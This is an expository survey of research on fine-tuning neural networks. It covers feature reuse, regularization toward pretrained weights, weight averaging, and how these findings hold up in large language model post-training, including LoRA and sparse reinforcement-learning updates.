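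Trivedi and colleagues explain that a second stage of training may not correct a head that relies on a shortcut, because if the shortcut already gives a low loss, little gradient reaches the more complex features. They therefore made the probing stage harder, for example by perturbing the features in the direction that most changed the head's predictions. On CIFAR-10, LP-FT with this change raised average accuracy from 86.8% to 89.0% on unfamiliar pictures, and from 69.2% to 74.4% on pictures damaged by noise, blur and the like. CKA similarity to the pretrained network was 0.78 to 0.79 in both cases, so the gain must have come from something other than smaller feature changes. On Living-17, where ordinary LP-FT already worked well, the modified probes made little difference.

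### When a network can both reuse and refine features

Ideally, fine-tuning would keep useful features and still adapt them. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) worked out when this is possible in diagonal linear networks, where each input number has its own hidden weight and output weight. Multiplying the two gives β, the input's total weight in the prediction. After pretraining, they kept the hidden weights and reset all the output weights to the same size.

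Many choices of β fit the fine-tuning data, and Anguita and colleagues derived a penalty that determines which one training reaches. Two numbers describe the penalty:

- Its order runs from 1, which favours using few inputs, to 2, which favours spreading weight over many.
- Its pretraining dependence runs from 0, where pretraining has no influence, to −1, where inputs that pretraining relied on are proportionally cheaper to use.

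For example, at order 2 and dependence −1, the penalty for an input is β² divided by the size of its pretrained weight. For the same β, an input with a pretrained weight of 4 has a quarter of the penalty of one with a pretrained weight of 1.

| Regime | Order | Dependence | What fine-tuning does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | 1 | 0 | Selects a few inputs afresh |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | 2 | −1 | Reuses pretrained inputs with little adaptation |
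| Lazy, independent of pretraining | 2 | 0 | Neither reuses nor selects |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | below 2 | below 0 | Reuses pretrained inputs and selects among them |

Order and dependence always add up to between 1 and 2, so no network can have order 1 and dependence −1. Beyond some point, stronger reuse reduces selectivity. A network can have some of both if its earlier layer starts pretraining with smaller weights than its later layer. Very large initial weights, or a large reset head, remove the influence of pretraining. The best balance depends on the task. When the target used every input from the pretraining task, stronger reuse gave lower error, but when it used only a tenth of them, more selectivity was better.

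Anguita and colleagues found a similar pattern in a ResNet-18 that they pretrained on 98 CIFAR-100 classes and fine-tuned on the other two, across 50 random choices of classes. Smaller initial weights in the early layers improved accuracy, though not consistently with each reduction in size. Fine-tuning also reduced the number of dimensions that the last layer used, but the remaining dimensions stayed aligned with the pretrained ones. A network can therefore reuse its features while narrowing them to what the target task needs.

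Anguita and colleagues also found that a head with smaller weights after pretraining helped at intermediate amounts of data, whereas in Kumar and colleagues' theory a head that starts near zero causes the distortion. The results are compatible because Anguita and colleagues measured accuracy on the fine-tuning task, where larger feature changes can help.

Of these studies, only Boursier and Flammarion's shows that fine-tuning destroyed something a new head could not recover, and it shows this for the old task in two-layer networks. In the deep image networks that Kirichenko and Rosenfeld tested, most of the failure came from the head. Either cause could explain the results for the CLIP networks with the largest drops in accuracy.

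## Whether staying close to the pretrained weights helps

If pretrained features are worth keeping, fine-tuning should work better when the weights are kept close to their pretrained values. Researchers have tried penalizing changes to the weights, setting hard limits on how far they can move, and averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights after training. Some wanted higher accuracy on the target task, while others wanted the network to remain good at its source task, the one it learned first, or to handle unfamiliar data.

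### A penalty centred on the pretrained weights

The usual penalty in fine-tuning is weight decay, which adds (α/2)·‖w‖² to the loss and pulls every weight towards zero. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, argue that the pretrained values are a more sensible reference point than zero. Their penalty, L2-SP (for "starting point"), is

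(α/2)·‖w − w⁰‖² + (β/2)·‖v‖²

Here w holds the weights of the transferred layers and w⁰ their pretrained values. The new head v has no pretrained values, so it gets ordinary weight decay.

One update step shows the difference. In this example, a weight had a pretrained value of 0.80 and is now 0.70, and α and the learning rate are both 0.1. The gradient of the target task's loss is −0.02, so raising the weight would lower that loss.

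- Weight decay adds 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.07 to the gradient, which becomes 0.05. The new weight is 0.70 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.695.
- L2-SP adds 0.1 × (0.70 − 0.80) = −0.01, so the gradient becomes −0.03. The new weight is 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.703.

Weight decay pushes the weight further from its pretrained value even though moving it back would reduce the task loss. If the target task does not use a weight, its gradient is zero, so weight decay would shrink it from 0.80 to about 0.29 in 100 steps, while L2-SP would leave it at 0.80.

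Li and colleagues also work out where training ends if the target loss is roughly quadratic. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature h, the final weight is

h/(h + α) · (best value for the target task) + α/(h + α) · (pretrained value)

With α = 0.1, the weights move 90% of the way to the target task's optimum along a direction with curvature 0.9, but only 9% of the way along one with curvature 0.01. The penalty therefore mostly preserves the pretrained weights along directions that the target data constrain only weakly.

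They fine-tuned ResNets on indoor scenes, dog breeds and everyday objects. For indoor scenes, the source task was Places 365, a dataset of scenes. For the other two, it was ImageNet. To measure what the network retained, they put the original head back on the fine-tuned features and tested it on the source task.

| Target task | Target accuracy: weight decay | Target accuracy: L2-SP | Loss on source task: weight decay | Loss on source task: L2-SP |
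|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 points | 5.3 points |
| Dog breeds | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Objects, 30 pictures per class | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Objects, 60 pictures per class | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 points | 3.6 points |

L2-SP did better on both measures, but its gain on the object task fell from 2.0 to 1.1 points when the training data doubled. A drop on the source task may also just mean that the old head no longer fits the features.

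Li and colleagues found that L2-SP also helped when they swapped the source tasks, so that a network pretrained on scenes had to learn dog breeds. However, the penalty can hurt on more distant tasks. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) confirms the gain on the object collection but reports that L2-SP did worse than weight decay on datasets chosen for being unlike ImageNet. On those datasets, it was usually best to apply L2-SP to the lower layers and weight decay to the upper layers, so that the upper layers could specialize. This fits the evidence that lower layers are more reusable than upper ones.

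### Protecting the weights that the old task needs

L2-SP treats every weight as equally worth keeping. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, holds some weights more firmly than others. After training on task A, the network trains on task B with the loss

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

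where θ\* holds the weights learned on task A. Fᵢ is the Fisher information of weight i, the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the network's outputs on task A. It is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably change those outputs. Suppose one weight has a Fisher information of 9, another has 0.01, and λ is 1. Moving each by 0.1 costs 0.045 for the first and 0.00005 for the second. Computing F requires some of the old data, though not much. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that 200 examples were enough for a stable estimate.

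Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a sequence of tasks, each using the same handwritten digits with a different fixed rearrangement of the pixels. With plain training, the network forgot the first task while learning the second. When changes to all weights were penalized equally, it retained much of the first task but could not learn the second properly. With EWC, it learned the second and retained the first. They also trained a single network on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level. Without EWC, the network's total score across the ten games never reached 1. With EWC, it learned several games but did not match ten separately trained networks.

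In a replication under the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirm that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows the learning of new tasks. The slower learning is a drawback in transfer learning, where often only performance on the target task matters. When Li and colleagues added Fisher weights to L2-SP, the networks retained 0.4 to 0.6 points more on the source task but were no more accurate on the target task.

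An equal penalty blocked learning in one study and improved it in the other, probably because the tasks in the second study had more in common. Rearranging the pixels makes the first layer's patterns useless, whereas classifying dog photographs uses many of the same edges and textures as classifying ImageNet images. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that the network used different early-layer weights for very different rearrangements but shared weights near the output.

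### Mixout and RecAdam

For text, Lee, Cho and Kang (2019), in *Mixout*, replaced the explicit penalty with random noise. At each step, mixout returns a randomly chosen share p of the weights to their pretrained values and scales up the changes in the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average the same. With p = 0.5, a weight that has moved from 0.50 to 0.60 acts as either 0.50 or 0.70. The size of this noise grows with the distance moved. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, a change of δ raises the average loss by about

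(h/2) · δ² · p/(1 − p)

so mixout behaves like a distance penalty that is stronger where the loss is more sensitive. Lee and colleagues report that it greatly improved both the average accuracy and the stability of BERT on GLUE tasks with little data. Part of that improvement probably came from compensating for the poor training recipe that Mosbach and colleagues later corrected.

RecAdam, which Chen, Hou and colleagues introduced in *Recall and Learn* (2020), builds a distance penalty into the Adam optimizer and phases it out. The loss at step t is

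λ(t) · L_target + (1 − λ(t)) · (γ/2) · ‖w − w⁰‖²

where λ(t) rises along an S-shaped curve from near 0 to near 1. Early training mostly holds the network in place, and late training mostly fits the target task. RecAdam therefore delays the departure from the pretrained weights without limiting how far they eventually go.

### A hard limit on distance

A penalty does not guarantee closeness either, because a strong enough gradient can outweigh it. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, set a maximum distance γ for each layer. If an update takes the layer's weights W beyond it, they scale the whole change back:

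W ← W⁰ + (W − W⁰) / max(1, ‖W − W⁰‖/γ)

For example, if γ is 1 and a layer has moved by 1.25, every change in that layer shrinks to 80% of its size.

They tried two measures of distance, the first of which was ordinary Euclidean distance. The second adds up the absolute changes in each unit's incoming weights, and the limit applies to every unit separately. They prefer the second because it gives a theoretical bound on test error that does not grow with the resolution of a convolutional network's feature maps. Both bounds are far too loose to predict real accuracy, so the evidence has to come from the experiments. The table gives target accuracy for an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-101.

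| Method | Aircraft | Flowers | Pets | Everyday objects | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 51.8 | 76.7 | 84.2 | 75.3 | 71.4 |
| Label smoothing | 60.9 | 86.5 | 90.5 | 80.0 | 78.1 |
| L2-SP | 60.2 | 83.1 | 86.2 | 79.9 | 77.1 |
| Euclidean limit | 69.6 | 86.9 | 90.5 | 78.5 | 79.8 |
| Limit per unit | 72.0 | 87.4 | 89.2 | 79.1 | 80.9 |

The limits beat the penalty on most datasets, though not on everyday objects. Label smoothing, which does not refer to the pretrained weights, also did slightly better than L2-SP, so some of the gain from staying close may come from general protection against overfitting. That cannot explain all of the gain, because with a smaller architecture, EfficientNet-B0, label smoothing raised the average by only 2.0 points, while L2-SP raised it by 7.8.

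On the pets dataset, Gouk and colleagues also varied the limit. A very tight limit stopped the network from learning the task, and a very loose one allowed slight overfitting. They did not measure what the networks retained of ImageNet.

### Holding the old outputs fixed

Another option is to let the weights move and constrain the network's answers. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, do this without any data from the old task:

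1. Run the new task's pictures through the original network and record its probabilities for the old labels.
2. Add a new head and train it alone.
3. Train the whole network to predict the new labels while keeping its old-label probabilities close to the recorded ones.

The loss in the third step, apart from weight decay, is

L_new − λ · Σᵢ yᵢ′ · log ŷᵢ′

where y′ and ŷ′ are the recorded and current probabilities after taking square roots and rescaling them to add up to 1. Recorded probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. This gives more influence to the less likely labels, which carry information about which classes the original network treats as similar. The penalty measures distance between outputs, as does the KL divergence in later work on forgetting in large language models.

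Li and Hoiem report that Learning without Forgetting was far better than ordinary fine-tuning on old tasks and usually somewhat better on new ones. Training the new head alone first, as LP-FT does, also greatly reduced forgetting when added to ordinary fine-tuning.

The method keeps the network's old outputs steady only on new images, which may look nothing like the old ones. Experiments with A-LTM, a nearly identical method, led its designers to conclude that the old data are necessary. Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of tasks. They started with networks trained on large datasets and then added tasks with small datasets, whereas the A-LTM experiments went from small datasets to large ones.

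### Robustness that fades during fine-tuning

Remembering the source task does not by itself make a network robust to unfamiliar pictures. Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness, which is accuracy on unfamiliar data beyond what one would expect from accuracy on familiar data:

ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f))

The function β comes from a curve fitted to many ordinary networks. On this curve, a network with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should reach about 79.5% on CIFAR-10.1. If it reached 83% instead, its effective robustness would be 3.5 points.

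Networks trained from scratch had almost no effective robustness at any stage. In pretrained networks, it rose early in fine-tuning, peaked and then gradually faded. Larger and more varied pretraining data gave a higher peak. By the end of fine-tuning, the effective robustness was gone on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, although some remained on artistic renditions and on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings.

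Andreassen and colleagues report that accuracy kept rising on both familiar and unfamiliar data, although Kumar and colleagues describe their result as accuracy on unfamiliar data levelling off. The pretrained network did lose its lead on unfamiliar data over ordinary networks with the same accuracy on familiar data, but this is weaker evidence of damage than a fall in accuracy would be.

They then tested whether maintaining accuracy on ImageNet would preserve the lead. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 69% to 39% on ImageNet. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did without them. The lead also faded when they trained only the last layer, and changes in the features cannot explain that because the features were frozen.

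### Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, had more success with a method that leaves fine-tuning alone. WiSE-FT fine-tunes the network in the ordinary way and then averages its weights θ₁ with the original weights θ₀:

θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

This requires a pretrained network that can already do the task. CLIP can, because it learned to match pictures with captions. It classifies a picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon", and the captions' features serve as its head. The table gives accuracy for a large CLIP network fine-tuned on ImageNet. The third column averages accuracy over five test sets: ObjectNet and the four ImageNet variants that Kumar and colleagues used.

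| α | ImageNet | Five unfamiliar test sets | ImageNet-A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 76.6 | 73.3 | 77.6 |
| 0.25 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| 0.75 | 87.0 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 | 65.4 |

Fine-tuning lowered the score on the unfamiliar sets by 4.7 points. The equal mixture scored 3.6 points higher than the pretrained network on those sets, and it also beat the fine-tuned network on ImageNet itself. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when a developer has no unfamiliar data for choosing α. The pretrained network does not have to be good at the task for averaging to help. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, the pretrained network scored 15.5, the fine-tuned one scored 39.9, and the network with their averaged weights scored 46.1.

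A small example shows why averaging weights fails when two networks arrange the same computation differently. Consider a network with two hidden units that outputs max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. The first unit has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1, and the second has −1 and −1. Swapping the units gives another network with the same output. But averaging the two networks sets every weight to zero, so the result outputs 0 for every input. If the target is x, both original networks fit it perfectly, but the loss rises and then falls along the straight line between them.

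WiSE-FT works only if the loss stays low along the whole line from the original weights θ₀ to the fine-tuned weights θ₁. Neyshabur and colleagues had found that the loss stays low between fine-tuned copies of one network, and Wortsman and colleagues found the same between the original network and its fine-tuned copy. At α = 0.5, halfway along the line, accuracy on the unfamiliar sets was 76.9%, well above the two networks' average of 71%. Fine-tuning had evidently not rearranged the network enough to make its weights incompatible with the old ones.

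To see why the mixture can beat both networks, they looked at the simpler case where only the head changes. Averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the outputs. The pretrained head was more confident on most unfamiliar pictures and the fine-tuned head on familiar ones, so the average tended to follow whichever head was more reliable for that kind of picture.

Networks without a ready-made head need a substitute for θ₀. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) averages the weights of a linear-probed network with those of one trained by LP-FT. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies WiSE-FT to language models to combine the varied answers of an early fine-tuning checkpoint with the accuracy of a later one.

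### Distance in weights and change in features

Most of these methods rest on the assumption that a network keeps similar features if its weights change little. This is roughly true of ordinary image networks. Li and colleagues used R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, to measure how well each unit's original activations predicted its activations after fine-tuning. With L2-SP, R² was close to 1 in the first layers and about 0.6 in the deepest. With weight decay, some first-layer units changed considerably, and R² was quite low in the deepest layers.

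However, how far the weights move is only loosely related to how much the features change. Rescaling a feature can move the weights a long way without changing any prediction. A small movement can also change a feature completely, as it does in the two-layer networks of Boursier and Flammarion. They prove that when the head learns much faster than the hidden layer, each hidden unit's weight vector keeps its length and can only turn. A new unit of length 0.01 that turns through a right angle moves by just 0.014 but computes an entirely different feature. An old unit of length 1 that turns by four degrees moves five times as far. A distance penalty suits this network because the units worth protecting happen to be the long ones.

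Fisher weights should correct for such differences, but they are only estimates. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested them by adding noise to the weights of a network that played the Atari game Breakout. Noise that mostly avoided the weights estimated to be important did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the estimates were informative. But noise confined to changes that the estimates predicted would have no effect lowered the score as much as the noise that mostly avoided important weights, so EWC does not penalize some changes that do harm.

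Penalizing changes in the features directly has not clearly worked better than penalizing changes in the weights. In a comparison by Gouk and colleagues, one such method, DELTA, averaged 77.6% with ResNet-101, against 77.1% for L2-SP. DELTA also let some layers move much further from their pretrained weights than a hard limit would.

How a network is kept close to its pretrained weights also matters. Wortsman and colleagues tried penalizing distance from CLIP's original weights, lowering the learning rate, and shortening training. No setting of any of these matched averaging's combinations of accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. Averaging lets the network fit the target task fully before moving it part of the way back toward the original weights, whereas a penalty affects training throughout.

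Staying close to the pretrained weights is not enough to make a method accurate on unfamiliar kinds of picture. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven ways of fine-tuning on six kinds of picture. Linear probing, which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, was the least accurate on unfamiliar kinds, at 61%, and full fine-tuning was the most accurate, at 73%. This is the reverse of Kumar and colleagues' average result, but their theory allows for it when the pretrained features are not good enough for the new pictures.

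## How the reuse findings held up in large language models

A large language model predicts the next token of a text. Pretraining alone lets it attempt many tasks from a written prompt, whereas BERT needed a new head and labelled examples. Developers then usually post-train the model. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both methods normally keep the pretrained output layer, so there is no randomly initialized head to train. Post-training therefore tests the earlier findings on feature reuse, training small parts of a model, subnetworks and top layers under new conditions.

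### Whether fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms

An early test used tasks so simple that the researchers knew what the model had learned. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, pretrained small Transformers to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, the number of b's in each string was always one more than the number of a's, so a model could count the a's and add one. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an old ability a wrapper.

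Models that had rarely counted b in pretraining learned wrappers and answered correctly only on strings with this pattern. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to make the models count a again. Models that had counted b more often in pretraining learned the intended task, as long as some training strings did not follow the pattern.

A second experiment used models that write children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. After one version of the initial fine-tuning, 12% of a model's stories still had a twist, the same share as for a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 56% for the model and 31% for the control. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, with 81% against the model's 75%. The model's ability to write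 twists had survived the initial fine-tuning, but here it only sped up the early retraining.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for reuse in a full-sized model, Llama-7B. The model read which objects were in which of seven boxes and had to name the contents of one box. They found 72 attention heads that could do this as well as the whole model when they replaced the output of every other attention head with its average. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B:

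| Model | Further training | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Guessing gives 14%, and random sets of heads scored about zero. The arithmetic data contained no boxes, so the improvement must have built on something the base model could already do. Goat and FLoat used more heads, 175 each, but these included most of the original ones and did the same jobs. Prakash and colleagues also took the outputs of the answer-fetching heads in the fine-tuned models and copied them into Llama-7B, which raised its accuracy to the fine-tuned level. But they left all the feed-forward layers in place throughout, so the 72 heads are not the whole mechanism.

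Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that such studies choose tasks the base model already does fairly well. They fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion weights on arithmetic that the models did badly at first, such as finding least common multiples. At each stage of fine-tuning, they identified the circuit, meaning the components and connections that mattered most to the output. They found that the connections changed two to three times as much as the components, and concluded that fine-tuning forms a new circuit.

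That comparison is somewhat uneven, because a component can stay in the circuit while most of its connections change. Before fine-tuning, the models also got most answers wrong, and the circuits found at that stage reproduced this behaviour, so it is unclear how much arithmetic ability there was to reuse.

To decide between these two accounts, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained to follow requests. Each prompt contradicted a fact the model knew, for example by stating that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The overlap in the table is the number of heads or connections important in both versions, divided by the number important in at least one. The last two columns give the share of prompts on which the model followed the false claim, before and after tuning.

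| Model | Overlap of heads | Overlap of connections | Followed a single false sentence | Followed a longer false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.61 | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.82 | 0.54 | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning adjusts the strength of existing heads and does not rewire the model. But they decided in advance to judge this by the overlap of heads, so changed connections could not alter the conclusion. Qwen's low overlap of connections fits Wang and colleagues' account about as well as it fits Pandere and colleagues'. Switching heads off provides better evidence. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the prompt made the base models follow false claims 31 to 83 points less often, while suppressing random heads in the later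 layers had almost no effect. The same heads also influenced the tuned models' answers, though less strongly.

The table also shows the effect of prompting, which the BERT experiments did not cover. Fine-tuning lowered Llama's rate of following a false sentence by 41 points, but expanding that sentence into a persuasive passage raised the tuned model's rate by 69 points. Changing the prompt can therefore bring back behaviour that fine-tuning seemed to have removed, so testing with only one form of prompt can overstate how much the model has changed.

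Studies of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, also find that these models use features of their base models in new ways. One example is backtracking, where the model abandons one approach and tries another. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) derived a direction from the base model's activations and added it to those of the reasoning model, which then backtracked more. This direction worked about as well as one taken from the reasoning model itself. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model already represented something relevant to backtracking, but only the reasoning model used it to backtrack.

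*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) proposes that training a model to reason mainly teaches it when to use abilities it already has. To test this, it steers a base model with a set of vectors, one for each kind of reasoning step, and uses the reasoning model's activations to decide when to apply each one. But the vectors are trained to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next tokens, so they could also add new skills, as could adapters trained on a frozen network.

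The prediction that fine-tuning reuses existing features therefore held, with qualifications. Components mostly keep their roles, but how they connect and when the model uses them change more, especially on tasks the base model does badly. The early authors knew the older literature. Jain and colleagues cite Kumar's theory of distortion and Aghajanyan's work on intrinsic dimension. Prakash and colleagues cite Merchant's and Kovaleva's studies of BERT. They also cite Kumar for the claim that instruction fine-tuning can destroy knowledge, although Kumar's experiments used image networks.

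### Whether a small trained part is enough

LoRA is now the usual counterpart of the adapters that researchers added to BERT. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

W + B·A

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so LoRA trains 8,192 numbers, or 0.05% as many. Higher ranks allow more complicated changes.

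Goat and FLoat can be compared directly because they were fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data, Goat with LoRA and FLoat with all weights trainable. Both reached 82% accuracy on the box task, and the original 72 heads accounted for nearly the same share of that accuracy in both models. At least in this pair, full fine-tuning did not produce a different way of doing the task.

In reinforcement learning, even smaller changes can be enough. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman, 2025), as cited in *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found that LoRA can match full training in this setting even at rank 1. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained a random 1% of a model's existing weights on mathematics or a sorting task and froze the rest. In models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, nearly all of 20 random subsets matched or beat full training.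 Performance stayed close to full training down to 0.05% of the weights, about 247,000 in the smaller model, and fell sharply at 0.01%. The small subsets needed learning rates at least 100 times higher, and more of their runs collapsed.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained one vector and added it to the activations at a single layer. This resembles training only BERT's biases, but at one layer. For many choices of layer, the vector recovered a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

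One reason may be that reinforcement learning provides little information. Marking an answer right or wrong provides at most one bit, however long the answer is, so 100,000 answers provide at most 100,000 bits. The 8,192 numbers in the LoRA example, at 16 bits each, could store 131,072 bits. Supervised fine-tuning provides a target for every token, so the model has far more to learn. This fits the older results, in which adapters and bias training fell behind mainly on large datasets.

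When the model has more to learn, it also matters where the trained parameters are placed. Wang and colleagues gave LoRA a higher rank in the layers where the circuit's connections had changed most. On their arithmetic tasks, this was on average 2.46% more accurate than ordinary LoRA with a similar number of parameters.

Training the same small part on a random network was a useful control in the older experiments, but it is not practical for reinforcement learning. A random network would almost never write a correct answer, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Unlike training on labelled data, which can teach a network a task it has never done correctly, learning from its own outputs can improve a network only if it already succeeds sometimes. The method therefore requires some reuse, which makes the success of very small trained parts less surprising. The prediction held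 best in this setting, which the designers of adapters had not considered.

### Whether one subnetwork carries the change

The lottery ticket experiments on BERT suggested that a fraction of the weights might be enough to learn a task. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, reported something similar without pruning. They compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, including training on human preferences, and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had trained for more than 8,000 steps, 86% were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

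Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two of the training runs from the start and froze every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models had slightly higher average scores, 41.9 against 40.3 in one case and 72.2 against 69.8 in the other. Their weights were nearly identical to those from full training. Two runs that differed only in random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

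How many weights changed depended mostly on whether the training text resembled the model's own output. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model had written left 91% of weights unchanged, compared with only about 7% for preference training on unfamiliar text. BERT's fine-tuning data never came from BERT, so the earlier experiments could not have revealed this difference.

Other researchers soon questioned what an unchanged weight means. Most of these models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with few digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. With a learning rate of one millionth, the Adam optimizer typically moves a weight by about 0.000001 per step. The weight would need about 61 steps in the same direction to get halfway to the next number, where rounding changes its stored value. Training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy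 in which small steps add up, but a comparison of the published bfloat16 weights misses any change too small to alter the rounded value.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured this effect in a 30-billion-weight model. They recorded the share of weights that changed at each update during reinforcement learning:

| Number format | Weights changed per update |
|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 99.46% |
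| 16-bit with more digits (FP16) | 2.43% |
| 16-bit with fewer digits (bfloat16) | 0.61% |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 0.07% |

Training was therefore changing almost every weight, but rounding hid most of the changes. These figures are for single updates, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues compared the start and end of whole runs, over which small changes can accumulate. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found the same pattern in a 1.5-billion-weight model with a 32-bit copy, where over 99.4% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same.

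Zhu and colleagues also criticized the original measurement, which ignored any difference below 0.00001. This threshold can hide real changes in the stored values of weights smaller than about 0.002. With a stricter test on a newer set of models, they found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. The contrast remained, though many models had changed more than one would expect from the earlier figures. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They add that, according to *RL's Razor*, it also mostly disappears when the weights are stored in 32 bits.

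Zhu and colleagues do not think that rounding is the whole explanation, because it does not account for which weights visibly change. In one layer of a 1.5-billion-weight model, five runs with different data and training methods changed many of the same weights. The overlap was 0.55 to 0.60, against 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. They argue that the pretrained weights steer reinforcement learning away from their strongest directions. To test this, they rotated some of the weights without changing the model's outputs, and the overlap disappeared. This supports their argument, but it also suggests that the changed weights do not show where the model does the task, because the rotated model did the task equally well even though training no longer favoured the same positions.

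Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues later accepted, in *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), that tiny updates and rounding together produce the sparsity. They also replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, which does not enlarge small updates. In an 8-billion-weight model, Adam visibly changed about 9% of the weights and gradient descent about 0.01%, but average accuracy on mathematics and science questions was nearly the same (55.6 and 55.8). The number of changed weights therefore depends heavily on the optimizer and is a poor measure of how much of the network a task needs.

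Sparse changes also occur outside reinforcement learning. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) cites a study of full fine-tuning in small language models in which 77% to 98% of the weights stored in bfloat16 never changed. Rounding can also hurt performance. The same paper cites a robot-control model that scored 10 when trained entirely in bfloat16 and 90 with 32-bit or mixed precision.

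The idea of one special subnetwork has therefore failed. Adewuyi and colleagues' random subsets are the strongest evidence against it, because nearly all of the subsets worked even though any two shared only about 0.5% of their combined weights. This extends a result from BERT, where Prasanna and colleagues found that even the parts judged least important could learn some tasks. Mukherjee and colleagues seem to have reached the question separately, since their 2025 paper cites the original lottery ticket hypothesis but neither Prasanna's study nor Chen's search for winning tickets in BERT. The redundancy that both BERT studies found did hold up.

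### Whether the change sits in the top layers

In BERT, the lowest layers barely changed and some tasks needed changes only near the top. Large language models do not show one consistent pattern:

- After reinforcement learning, Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar share of changed weights in almost every layer. Only the normalization parameters stayed nearly constant.
- After supervised fine-tuning, changes were largest in the middle layers, according to *Sparsity Curse* (2026).
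- When Wang and colleagues taught models arithmetic, connections changed most in the middle layers, and new components appeared in the middle and later ones. The lowest layers changed least, as in BERT.
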